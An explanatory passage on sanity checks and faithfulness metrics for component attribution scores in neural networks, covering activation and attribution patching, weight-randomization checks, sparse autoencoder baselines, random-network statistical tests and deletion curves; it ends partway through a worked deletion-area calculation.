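# Sanity checks and faithfulness metrics for component attribution scores

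## What a component attribution score claims

Component attribution is a way of explaining a trained neural network by scoring its internal parts. A component is any part on which a researcher can intervene, such as a neuron, an attention head, an MLP block, a learned feature, or a connection between two of these. Its attribution score represents how much it contributes to a chosen measure of the output, on one input or averaged over a dataset. Component attribution is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of which computations inside an AI model produce a given behavior. Researchers use the scores to choose a few parts of a large model to study closely, and sometimes to choose which parts to change. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) used them to find which components to switch off so that an image classifier would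 forget a whole class.

These uses assume that the scores reflect how the model works, but nothing guarantees this. An attribution method ranks all the components of any network, even an untrained one. Sanity checks are experiments meant to catch rankings that have little to do with what the network computes.

### Transformers as a graph of components

Most of the work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. That vector starts the residual stream, a running sum that passes through all the layers. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another. MLP blocks (multilayer perceptrons, small networks made of thousands of neurons) process each position separately. Each head and block reads from the stream and adds its result back.

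Because component outputs are added together, each one can reach any later component, even many layers later. We can therefore draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output feeds another. A circuit is a subset of these components or edges that researchers believe produces a behavior.

The graphs are large. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines five models, each with between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks combined, and between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that much of this research still relies on, has 32,491 edges between its heads and blocks.

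### Activation patching and its fast estimates

A component attribution score estimates how an intervention on the component would change the model's output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses the opening "The keys on the cabinet", after which a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". The output measure, y, can be the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is". A contrasting input, "The key on the cabinet", changes only the subject to the singular, so "is" should now be more probable. To ablate a component is to replace its activation, the value it computes on a given input, with zero, an average over many inputs, or its value on another input.

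Activation patching is ablation with a value from the contrasting input. The researcher runs the model on the singular sentence and saves the activation of, say, one attention head. A second run, on the plural sentence, uses that saved value in place of the head's own. Write x for the clean input, x′ for the contrasting one and n(x) for the activation of component n. The effect is the patched output minus the clean output:

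effect(n) = y(x, with n set to n(x′)) − y(x)

A large negative value means that much of the preference for "are" depended on that head's clean value. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) takes the absolute value, which keeps the size of the effect but drops its direction.

The score is exact, but only for this pair of inputs and this replacement. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from a prompt about the Louvre locates components that process the landmark, while patching in activations from the Italian version of the prompt locates components that process the language. The same head may correctly score high in the first experiment and near zero in the second.

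Activation patching costs one forward pass (one run of the model) per component. For a few hundred heads that is bearable. If one counts every neuron separately at every token position, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla has 2.7 billion of them on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching avoids the repeated runs with a gradient, the slope of the output measure for a very small change in the activation:

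estimate(n) = (n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂y/∂n, with the gradient taken at x

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all components at once. The estimate assumes that the slope at the clean input stays constant all the way to the contrasting value.

Kramár and colleagues found two common cases in which an important component can be missed under that assumption. One is saturation. Suppose the output is the smaller of 1 and n, where n is 2 on the clean input and 0 on the contrasting one. Patching lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the output is flat around n = 2, so the gradient estimate is zero. The softmax in attention heads has flat regions like this.

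The other is cancellation, which can occur when a component pushes the output up directly but down through later components. If the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is +1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% makes it −9.9 and the total +0.1, a tenth of its true value. Their variant AtP* recomputes the attention softmax to deal with saturation. To deal with cancellation, it repeats the estimate, setting the gradient through a different layer to zero each time.

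Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the gradient estimate to edges. It multiplies the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input. Hanna and colleagues introduced EAP-IG, which replaces the single gradient with an average of gradients at several points (they use five) on the straight line between the embeddings of the two inputs. Some of those points lie outside the flat region, so a saturated component no longer gets a score near zero. Averaging also allows output measures that plain EAP cannot handle, such as the divergence between the patched and the normal output distributions, whose gradient is always zero at the clean input.

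Relevance patching (*RelP*; Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the activation difference but changes the factor that multiplies it. To compute that factor, the method starts from the output measure and passes it backward layer by layer, dividing it among each layer's inputs roughly in proportion to their contributions. Where a layer's nonlinearity makes this division difficult, a fixed rule treats part of the layer as constant. In an attention head, for example, the rule freezes the attention weights.

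Their results on GPT-2 Large show how much this can matter. They used 100 prompts in which the model has to name the person who receives an object. For MLP outputs, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP's gains were smaller for attention outputs. These correlations measure only closeness to activation patching, and don't show whether the activation-patching effect is the quantity one wanted.

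### Averages, sets and saliency maps

The formulas above give local scores, each for one pair of inputs. Papers mostly report an average over a dataset, which can hide local effects. Kramár and colleagues found components that had a real effect only when one particular name was in the prompt. Averaging over many names makes such a component look unimportant.

Averaging over inputs can also cancel effects of opposite sign. A head that raises the output measure by 1 on half the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other half has an average effect of 0 but an average absolute effect of 1. Kramár and colleagues define the true contribution as the absolute value of the average effect, but their gradient estimate takes absolute values before averaging, so the estimate and its target are slightly different quantities even without any error in the gradient.

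Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the dataset score as a population mean that researchers can only estimate from a sample. The effects it averages vary widely from input to input. Li and Subramani take the top-scored components on each example and, instead of averaging at this step, keep those that recur in a set share of the examples, such as half.

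The effects of single components also need not add up to the joint effect of a set, which one measures by overwriting all the set's activations in a single run of the model. Shah and colleagues define component attribution so that the sum of the scores of the components left in place, plus a constant, should predict the output after the rest are ablated. They get the scores by ablating many random subsets and fitting a linear regression to the outcomes, and they judge the scores by how well their sums predict ablations held out of the fit.

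Circuits raise the same problem. Hanna and colleagues call a circuit faithful if corrupting every edge outside it preserves the model's behavior. Faithfulness is therefore a property of the whole set of edges, but researchers usually choose the edges by their individual scores. Hanna and colleagues note that circuits chosen this way are imperfect even when the scores come from exact patching rather than an approximation.

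Most tests for component scores were first developed for saliency maps, which score the parts of an input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two kinds of attribution share techniques. Methods of both kinds remove parts of the input or model, use gradients, or fit a linear model to the results of removals.

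Saliency maps and component scores are both hard to test by altering what they score. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) objected to testing a saliency map by altering its top pixels and watching the prediction fall. The prediction may fall because the altered image looks unlike anything in the training data, and they could find no empirical test that separated this artifact from a faulty model or a faulty attribution method. Shah and colleagues similarly warn that setting a component to zero feeds the rest of the network unusual values rather than removing the component. Component scores are also harder to check by inspection, because people can notice that a saliency map highlights the sky instead of the bird, but nobody has an intuition for what the seventh head in layer nine should score.

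### Three components and several right answers

Sensible scores can diverge widely even in a very small network. Let the output be y = min(1, a + b), and let a third component, c, have no influence on it. On the clean input, all three components equal 1, so y = 1. Ablation sets a component to 0, and the effect is the size of the drop in y. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used the same function of two inputs to criticize saliency methods.

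Ablating a alone leaves the output at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so the effect is 0. Ablating b or c alone also has an effect of 0. Ablating a and b together lowers the output to 0, an effect of 1, even though their single effects sum to 0.

The gradient does no better, because at a + b = 2 the output has already stopped rising. Its slope is zero for both a and b, so they get the same score as the idle c. RelP also gives a and b zero if the network computes the function as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, because the ReLU is off at this point and passes no relevance back.

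Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues that EAP-IG is named after, averages the slope along the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). The slope for a is 1 over the first half of the line, where a + b is below 1, and 0 over the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in a, which is 1, gives a score of 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.5 for b and 0 for c. The scores must add up to the difference in output between the two ends of the line, which is 1 here, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. With only the five points that Hanna and colleagues use, a and b each score 0.4, because two of the five points fall on the sloping part.

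We can also ablate every component and then restore just one. Restoring either a or b raises the output from 0 to 1. Alternatively, we can follow Shah and colleagues and fit a linear model to random ablations. If each component is ablated independently with probability p, then a affects the output exactly when b is ablated, so the fitted score of a is p.

| Procedure | a | b | c | What the number measures |
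|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate one component | 0 | 0 | 0 | Loss when only this component goes |
| Gradient at the clean input | 0 | 0 | 0 | Effect of a tiny change |
| Restore one component | 1 | 1 | 0 | Gain from this component alone |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Share of the total change |
| Linear fit to random ablations | p | p | 0 | Average loss when others may be missing too |

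Which score is right depends on the question. An engineer who plans to delete only one component can rely on the zeros, since removing a alone loses nothing. Deleting every component that scored zero, however, would remove the whole output. Someone who wants to list the components involved in the computation needs a score that separates a and b from c, and neither single ablation nor the gradient provides one. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the choice in terms of necessity and sufficiency. Ablating a component in a clean run tests whether it is necessary for the behavior, restoring it in a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient, and neither result implies the other.

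The example also complicates judging estimates by how closely they match activation patching. The gradient estimate for a and the exact single-ablation effect are both 0, so they match perfectly, while integrated gradients are off by 0.5. Integrated gradients still give the more useful answer here, because they differ from the quantity that EAP-IG is supposed to approximate.

Integrated gradients can also fail where single ablation succeeds. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a starting point of zero for both. The output equals x₁ all along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), so integrated gradients give x₁ all the credit and x₂ none. Yet setting either input to 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0. The Shapley value, which averages a component's effect over every order of adding the components, gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues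 call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either method's answer here.

Circuits have the same ambiguity. In the three-component network, a alone is a faithful circuit, because the output is still 1 when b and c are ablated. The same is true of b alone. A search for the smallest faithful circuit will return one and omit the other, depending on something arbitrary, such as the search order.

This kind of redundancy seems to occur in real models. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) searched GPT-2 small by both ablation and restoration. It labelled the edges that only restoration found as OR edges, because either of two such edges is enough to keep a later component working. Removing one OR edge hardly changed the model's output, but this is partly a result of the labelling, since an edge with a large single effect would have received another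 label. Stronger evidence of redundancy is that the OR edges into a given component came almost exclusively from components with the same function, as one would expect of spare copies. According to the paper's analysis, gradient estimates at the clean input miss OR edges, while a greedy search that ablates edges one after another keeps some of them. Unlike min(1, a + b), real models are also complicated by self-repair, in which later components change their output to make up for an ablated one.

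No single test covers all of this. Randomizing the weights can expose scores that never depended on what the network learned. Deletion and insertion curves can reveal a ranking that puts idle components above working ones, and removing the top neurons can reveal one that is no better than chance. Using a different ablation can show that a score's size depends on the replacement value. A matched random control can show that a circuit matters no more than other sets of its size. Retraining after removal can identify components whose work the rest of the network can relearn. Comparing methods and runs can reveal scores that change with the estimator or the sample.

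## Networks with random weights and tasks the model never learned

An explanation of a trained network should depend on what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests saliency maps against this requirement in two experiments on image classifiers. In the parameter-randomization check, a researcher computes the saliency map for an image, replaces the network's weights with random ones, recomputes the map and measures how similar the two maps are. In the label check, the researcher trains a second network of the same architecture on the same images with shuffled labels. This network can only memorize the labels, so it does no better than guessing on new images even though it fits more than 95% of its training images. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a network that learned the real labels.

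The reasoning depends on invariance, which means that the explanation stays the same when the model or the data changes. If a method highlights the same parts of a CT scan after the diagnoses are assigned at random, those parts can't explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in two ways. In the cascade, they started at the output layer and worked down, randomizing one more layer at each step and keeping the layers above it random. In the other, they randomized a single layer and left the rest alone. This shows which layers a map depends on.

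In Inception v3, a large image classifier, the plain gradient and GradCAM both passed because their maps changed under the cascade. GradCAM uses gradients to weight the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop, which follows the gradient backward but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU, failed because its maps stayed almost the same even when no trained weight was left. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the maps from GradCAM and Guided Backprop, also failed. The failing maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that needs neither a network nor training data.

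In the integrated gradients maps, the bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the absolute values in the old and new maps were still rank-correlated. When the signs were included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the similarity between the maps to the input image. Integrated gradients multiplies a gradient by the pixel values, which randomization does not change.

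### The weight check for components

The same check carries over to the attention heads of a language model:

1. Score every head on a fixed set of input pairs, with a fixed output measure.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones.
3. Score every head again on the same pairs.
4. Compare the new ranking with the original.
5. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain.

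The comparison in step 4 needs a chance level. Two random selections of 10% of the heads share a tenth of their members on average, for a Jaccard index of about 0.05.

The weight check also needs more than one measure of similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) applies it to a vision transformer (a transformer that processes patches of an image) with a built-in saliency map. After full randomization, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was still 0.963, which suggests that the map clearly failed the check. But the top tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the chance level of 0.10, which suggests a clear pass. Cosine similarity is unreliable here because smooth maps without negative values all point in roughly the same direction. Component scores also have no negative values when researchers report absolute effects, as Kramár and colleagues do.

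"Full randomization" may also leave many trained weights unchanged. The cascade in *Playing the network backward* (2026) re-initializes the convolutional and linear layers of a vision transformer but keeps the trained query, key and value weights of the attention heads. Using this cascade to test head scores would preserve the weights that determine where each head attends.

Nobody appears to have published a cascade of this kind for the scores of heads or neurons. The closest experiment is in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), a paper on algorithms that search for circuits. It uses "reset networks", made by permuting the query, key and value weights and the MLP biases in every layer. Permutation destroys the model's function but preserves properties such as the average size of the activations in each layer. The algorithms then search the reset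 network for a circuit whose output matches that of the original model. The search should do worse there because the reset network doesn't show the original behavior, and the experiment checks whether it does. But the experiment scrambles all layers at once and evaluates whole circuits, so it doesn't show how much the ranking of single heads would change.

An exact activation-patching effect is calculated from the model's outputs, which depend on its weights, so it can't fail in the way Guided Backprop does. A gradient estimate of the effect can still fail, as can a search that turns scores into a circuit, or the meaning a researcher attaches to a component.

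The gradient estimate has the same weakness as integrated gradients on images, because the activation difference n(x′) − n(x) is one of its factors. Randomizing layers from the top down leaves the lower layers intact, so for a head in an early layer the difference stays the same and only the gradient changes. Suppose the difference for head A is ten times as long as for head B, and the random layers above give both heads gradients of the same typical length in independent random directions. Then A gets the larger absolute score in about 94% of random draws (exactly (2/π)·arctan 10), but the larger signed score in only half of them. If A also ranked above B in the trained model, it will usually still do so by absolute score after everything learned above the two heads is lost.

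RelP keeps the activation difference too, so the same calculation applies to it. Relevance methods can also lose sensitivity to the weights for numerical reasons. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that randomizing the last three layers of the image classifier VGG16 made little difference to the maps from SplitLRP, a relevance method that works on a version of the network with only non-negative weights. The paper attributes this to exploding gradients, which overwhelm the last layers' contribution.

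### Why the check cannot rank methods

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2023), Binder, Weber and colleagues argued against preferring the method whose scores change most under randomization. They started from the fact that Guided Backprop and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, the family of methods RelP belongs to, do badly in the weight check but well in another test. In that test, the researchers blurred the top-scored regions of an image and measured how much the classifier's confidence fell. These methods clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input, and integrated gradients.

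Part of the explanation is noise. Binder and colleagues prove that a map of random values, unrelated to the image, comes close to the lowest similarity score that the usual measure allows. A method that outputs noise therefore does very well on this test. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps them too. A random ranking of heads would do just as well. Scoring the unchanged model twice would reveal a ranking that changes randomly between runs, but it wouldn't reveal noise that is a fixed function of the weights, since that noise is the same each time.

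Randomization also changes the model less than one might think. ResNet-34, an image classifier, has skip connections that copy the signal past each group of layers. When Binder and colleagues randomized one of its layers, the 1,000 class scores remained strongly correlated with their old values, so a faithful explanation of those scores should not change much either. Transformers have a similar connection in the residual stream, which runs past every head and MLP block. Randomizing one middle layer therefore leaves each earlier head's direct route to the output intact.

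Even in a network without skip connections, the layers below the random part still respond strongly to some features of the input and not at all to others. A feature they don't respond to can't influence the output, whatever the random weights above them are. Binder and colleagues prove that, for a single neuron with random weights, inputs with large activations will probably contribute more than inputs with small ones, a result similar to the 94% calculation above. So randomizing the weights can change a faithful explanation only so much, and an explanation that changes more than that is less faithful.

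They accept the original idea that changing the parameters should change the explanation, but advise using the similarity score only as a yes-or-no test of whether randomization has any effect. They also suggest randomizing from the bottom up, which removes the strongly activated features first, or leaving out whatever passes through skip connections. However, these refinements have to be adapted to each architecture.

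Component scores can also be checked by running activation patching in the randomized network. If the exact effects mostly keep the order they had before randomization, a gradient estimate that keeps this order is correct. If the exact effects are reshuffled but the estimate isn't, the estimate reflects something other than those effects, such as the size of the activations.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy with a reporting checklist, calls both of Adebayo and colleagues' checks necessary but not sufficient. A head ranking that passes the weight check depends on the weights in some way, but it may still rank every head incorrectly.

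### Features found in untrained transformers

A component's meaning is harder to validate than its score. Many recent attribution methods score learned features instead of neurons. These features usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct a model's activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, or latent, counts as a feature. A language model then reads texts that activate the latent and writes a short explanation, such as "legal terms".

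Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether this procedure needs a trained model. They used Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers published the weights from every stage of training, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on five versions of each model:

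| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | All weights, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | All weights except those that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens |
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training began |
| Control | The vector for each token, drawn anew at every occurrence; the model's other weights stay trained |

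To grade an explanation, they gave a language model texts with some tokens marked and asked it to judge, from the explanation alone, whether the marked tokens activate the latent. They did this for 100 latents per autoencoder. In the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the randomized versions scored lower than the trained one. Earlier work on one-layer transformers also found that this kind of score separated trained models from random ones.

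Only the control breaks the link between a word and its vector, which suggests why random models do so well. In a random transformer, the word "court" still enters as the same vector every time, and the random layers turn it into something an autoencoder can pick out. The autoencoder can therefore have a latent that is active on "court", with an accurate explanation, even though the transformer has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues discuss whether random layers preserve or amplify sparse structure already present in language, but leave the question open.

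One measurement, how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens, did distinguish the trained models from the randomized ones. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later features are more abstract. In the randomized models it stayed low, so the latents were mostly detectors for one or a few words. A latent can get a good explanation score whether it is such a detector or represents a learned concept, and even an exact attribution score doesn't show which it is.

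Heap and colleagues also found that a common quality measure is meaningless for a random model. It measures how much of the model's accuracy at predicting text survives when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activation, but a random model has no accuracy to preserve. A weight check on component scores has the same problem, because a random model prefers "are" over "is" only by chance, and its component scores measure effects on that chance preference.

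Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this by keeping the language model trained and randomizing the autoencoder. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each latent is active, and its decoder holds the direction that the latent adds to the activation. They froze the decoder at random values, froze the encoder, or used a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions could move only while their cosine similarity with the random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above.

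On activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, these baselines came close to fully trained autoencoders:

| Measure | Baseline | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance of the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Score of automatic explanations | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a concept with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted editing of the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The soft-frozen version is only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a perpendicular part 0.6 times as long as the whole, which leaves room for a good deal of learning. Even so, the editing result bears on component scores, because editing is an intervention. Editing features held near random directions controlled the model about as well as editing freely learned ones. A large effect from intervening on a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model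 uses the feature as a unit.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space to count how many an autoencoder recovers. When some directions occurred far more often than others, as happens in real models, all four autoencoder architectures explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all among the most frequent. The fourth, which allows a fixed number of active latents per input, recovered 43%.

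### Circuits and algorithms in random networks

Circuit searches can go wrong in a different way, because a search that always returns a circuit will return one for a random network too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could try every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In it they found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 ways to read the neurons as logic gates that matched the neurons' activations.

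These numbers come from trained networks. For random networks, Méloux and colleagues report only that those that happen to compute a logic gate without any training also contain several valid explanations. This result is narrower than the claim that circuits exist in random networks. If a random network computes XOR, a circuit that reproduces that computation isn't false, but finding a perfect circuit is no evidence that training produced it.

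As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger result for random language models. The result is about causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher pairs a variable of the algorithm with part of the network's activations, overwrites that part with its value from another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange-intervention accuracy. The researcher can first transform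 the activations with an alignment map, trained to make the predictions come true, so the variable need not be paired with particular neurons.

The task was again to name the person who receives an object, in sentences that mention two people. The candidate algorithm has one internal variable, the order in which the names repeat. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and only the larger ones learn the task. With a flexible non-linear map, accuracy reached 100% in randomly initialized models of every size, though none of them can do the task.

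They also prove that such a map exists for any algorithm and any network under five assumptions, including that every layer keeps all the information about the input and that the network solves the task. The proof alone is less alarming than it sounds, because the map it constructs amounts to extreme overfitting and isn't guaranteed to work on new inputs. The experiments matter more because the researchers trained the maps on limited data and tested them on held-out examples. The experiments also include models that don't solve the task, which the theorem doesn't cover.

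Linear maps, by contrast, approached perfect accuracy only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy over the course of training roughly followed the model's own success at the task. So the false positives came from the power of the trained map, not from overwriting activations as such. This is reassuring for scores of heads and neurons, which involve no trained map. It is less so for scores of sparse-autoencoder features, because an autoencoder is itself trained to translate between activations and features, though not to make a particular algorithm fit.

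### Testing against random copies

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes comparison with random networks as a routine statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found "active" brain regions because the standard analysis at the time didn't correct for the large number of regions it tested. The paper calls an explanation a "dead salmon" if a full analysis produces it from a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

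The researcher first chooses a statistic T that measures how good an explanation is, such as the accuracy of a circuit. Next comes the whole analysis on the trained model and on B random copies of it. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies with T at least as large as in the trained model) / (B + 1)

If none of the B copies reaches the trained model's value, p equals 1/(B + 1), the smallest value the test can give. With 20 copies, this is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100 copies, it is about 0.0099. The test controls the false-positive rate for any B, and adding copies only makes the possible p-values more closely spaced.

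Besides a copy with fully random weights, the comparison can use a copy with a single random block, a partly trained checkpoint, randomly rotated activations, or a model or analysis with shuffled labels. Some of these take at most one forward pass. Each tests something different. For example, randomizing everything except the trained embeddings tests whether a result goes beyond what was already in the word vectors.

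The paper demonstrates the test on probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. In BERT, a language model from 2018, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but at no layer were they significantly better than probes on 100 randomized copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. The other layers also contain part-of-speech information, but much of it is already in the word vectors and is preserved by random layers. In a Pythia model, a probe for the location of places passed in the final layers.

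There is no comparable demonstration for component scores. For attribution methods, the paper suggests using the correlation between the scores and the actual effects of interventions as T. But gradients may well predict the effects of interventions in a random network too. A high p-value would then show only that the estimate is no more accurate in the trained model than in a random one, not that the estimate is wrong.

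Testing heads one by one brings back the problem from the salmon study, where some of many tests are likely to pass by chance. GPT-2 small has 144 heads. The simplest correction divides the threshold of 0.05 by 144, which gives about 0.00035, and a p-value that small requires at least 2,879 random copies. If T is instead the highest score of any head, only one test is needed, and 20 copies are enough to make a p-value below 0.05 possible.

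A low p-value also doesn't show which of several rival explanations is right when all of them beat the random copies. Redundant components cause this problem, as in the network min(1, a + b), and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how an extra intervention can settle a similar case. Two internal nodes, A and B, both copy the input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Forcing A to 1 makes the network output 1 whatever the input, but the circuit with only B predicts an output equal to X, which is wrong when X is 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both nodes. According to the paper, finding interventions that separate the rivals in a large model is an open problem.

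### A nonsense task with thirty nodes

Another check keeps the trained model unchanged and searches for a circuit for a task the model never learned. This resembles the label check of Adebayo and colleagues but requires no new training. If the search finds a circuit for the nonsense task, the search itself must have assembled at least part of that circuit.

A 2026 replication of work on weight-sparse transformers includes such a test. In the original 2025 work, Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which only a small fraction of the weights are nonzero. To extract a circuit, they used an optimizer to find a small set of nodes (single entries in the vectors that the model's parts read and write) that performs a task well while every other node stays fixed at its average value. They report that weight-sparse models have smaller circuits than ordinary models, and that people can understand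 these circuits.

A replication of this work mostly confirmed the difference in size. The difference held on two tasks that require choosing a pronoun, but on a third task, ending a sentence with a period or a question mark, it held for only two of the sparse models. The circuits also looked interpretable. The replication used zeros instead of averages because zeros usually gave smaller circuits for the same error.

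In the simplest task, the model should continue a prompt such as "when Rita was tired," with "she". In the nonsense version, the correct continuation is "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. On the real task, a circuit of about 10 nodes reached a similar error.

The gap is evidence in favor of pruning, since the real behavior was easier to find. The nonsense circuit may also have some basis in the model, because it can draw on the model's real ability to tell female names from male ones. But 30 nodes is a very small part of such a model, and without the comparison a circuit of that size would look like a discovery. A claim that a circuit is small therefore needs a comparison with a circuit found for a nonsense task.

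Comparing the pruned and original models node by node revealed more problems. In one pronoun circuit, all the attention nodes belong to a single head. In the original model, this head attends strongly from the last word to the name. In the pruned model, it attends to every word equally, and the circuit still works because its remaining nodes are active almost only on names. The circuit therefore omits a step that the original model performs.

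Other nodes changed their role. One has negative activations on female names in the pruned model but positive activations on male names in the original. Another separates questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original. In both cases, an interpretation based on the pruned model's activations would be wrong about the original, even if the circuit did the task perfectly.

The search also gave different answers on different runs. In the second pronoun task, the pronoun must match the first of two people. The training prompts always paired a man with a woman, so two rules fit them equally well: match the first person's gender, or take the opposite of the second's. Prompts with two men or two women distinguish the rules. On these, the original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it can't have been using the second rule. The researcher pruned it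 100 times with different random seeds and kept the 77 runs with low training error. Many of these circuits still learned the wrong rule, giving the right pronoun a probability near zero on the new prompts.

Layer normalization is one way a pruned model can perform well without working as the original did. It rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the final prediction. If many nodes in the original model each push the stream slightly toward the right word, pruning removes most of them and shrinks the stream. The normalization then magnifies what is left, so a few nodes can have the effect of many. When the researcher fixed the scaling factors at their values from the original model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same quality. These circuits generalized better to the new prompts in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so fixing the factors doesn't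 fully solve the problem.

Before the replication, other researchers had found masks that make vision models with random weights perform well. One reader objected that a search through enough random subnetworks will eventually find one that works, and that this doesn't mean the structure of a trained network tells us nothing about its function. The reader also thought the masks were an example of the lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that random networks contain small subnetworks that train especially well. The researcher answered that lottery tickets still need training, whereas the masked networks had not been trained, and the reader conceded the point.

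Another reply, from a researcher who works on splitting a model's weights into separate mechanisms, offered a general explanation. In a large graph, a search can find nodes to ablate whose effects cancel in the way the task requires. Suppose a model's output is the sum of three nodes, k = 1, p = 6 and q = −6. The full model outputs 1. Ablating p and q together leaves the output at 1, so k alone looks like a faithful circuit, although p and q each have six times its effect. If the nonsense task requires an output of 7, the search ablates only q. Ablating different subsets of these three nodes can produce six different outputs, and a real model has thousands of nodes.

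The proposed remedy is to ablate random subsets of the components outside the circuit, rather than all of them at once. If k were the whole mechanism, ablating any subset of them would leave the output at 1. But ablating p alone gives −5 and ablating q alone gives 7, so half of all random subsets show that the claim is false. In a stricter version, an adversary picks the subset that does the most damage. According to the same reply, this also makes it unnecessary to fix the scaling factors of the normalization. But an adversary with too much freedom can break even a faithful circuit by combining small random effects into a large one for a particular input. The researcher therefore makes the adversary commit to one choice of ablations for a whole batch of inputs.

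## Deletion and insertion curves in the MIB benchmark

A ranking of components defines many circuits, one for each possible cutoff. Testing only one circuit makes the result depend on the chosen size. Deletion and insertion curves avoid this by testing circuits across the whole range of sizes.

For a deletion curve, the researcher starts with the full model and ablates components one at a time, from highest score to lowest, recording the output measure at each step. If the ranking is good, the output falls early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. For an insertion curve, the researcher starts with every component ablated and restores them in the same order. The output should then rise early if the ranking is good, so a larger area is better.

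Both are easy to work out for the network min(1, a + b) with its idle third component c. Take the order a, b, c. The output starts at 1 and stays there when we ablate a, because b alone still supplies the full value. Ablating b brings the output down to 0, and ablating c changes nothing. With 0, 1/3, 2/3 and all of the components gone, the output is therefore 1, 1, 0 and 0. The trapezoid rule connects these points with straight lines and adds up the areas beneath them:

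deletion area = 1/3 · [(1 + 1)/2 + (1 + 0)/2 + (0 + 0)/2] = 0.50

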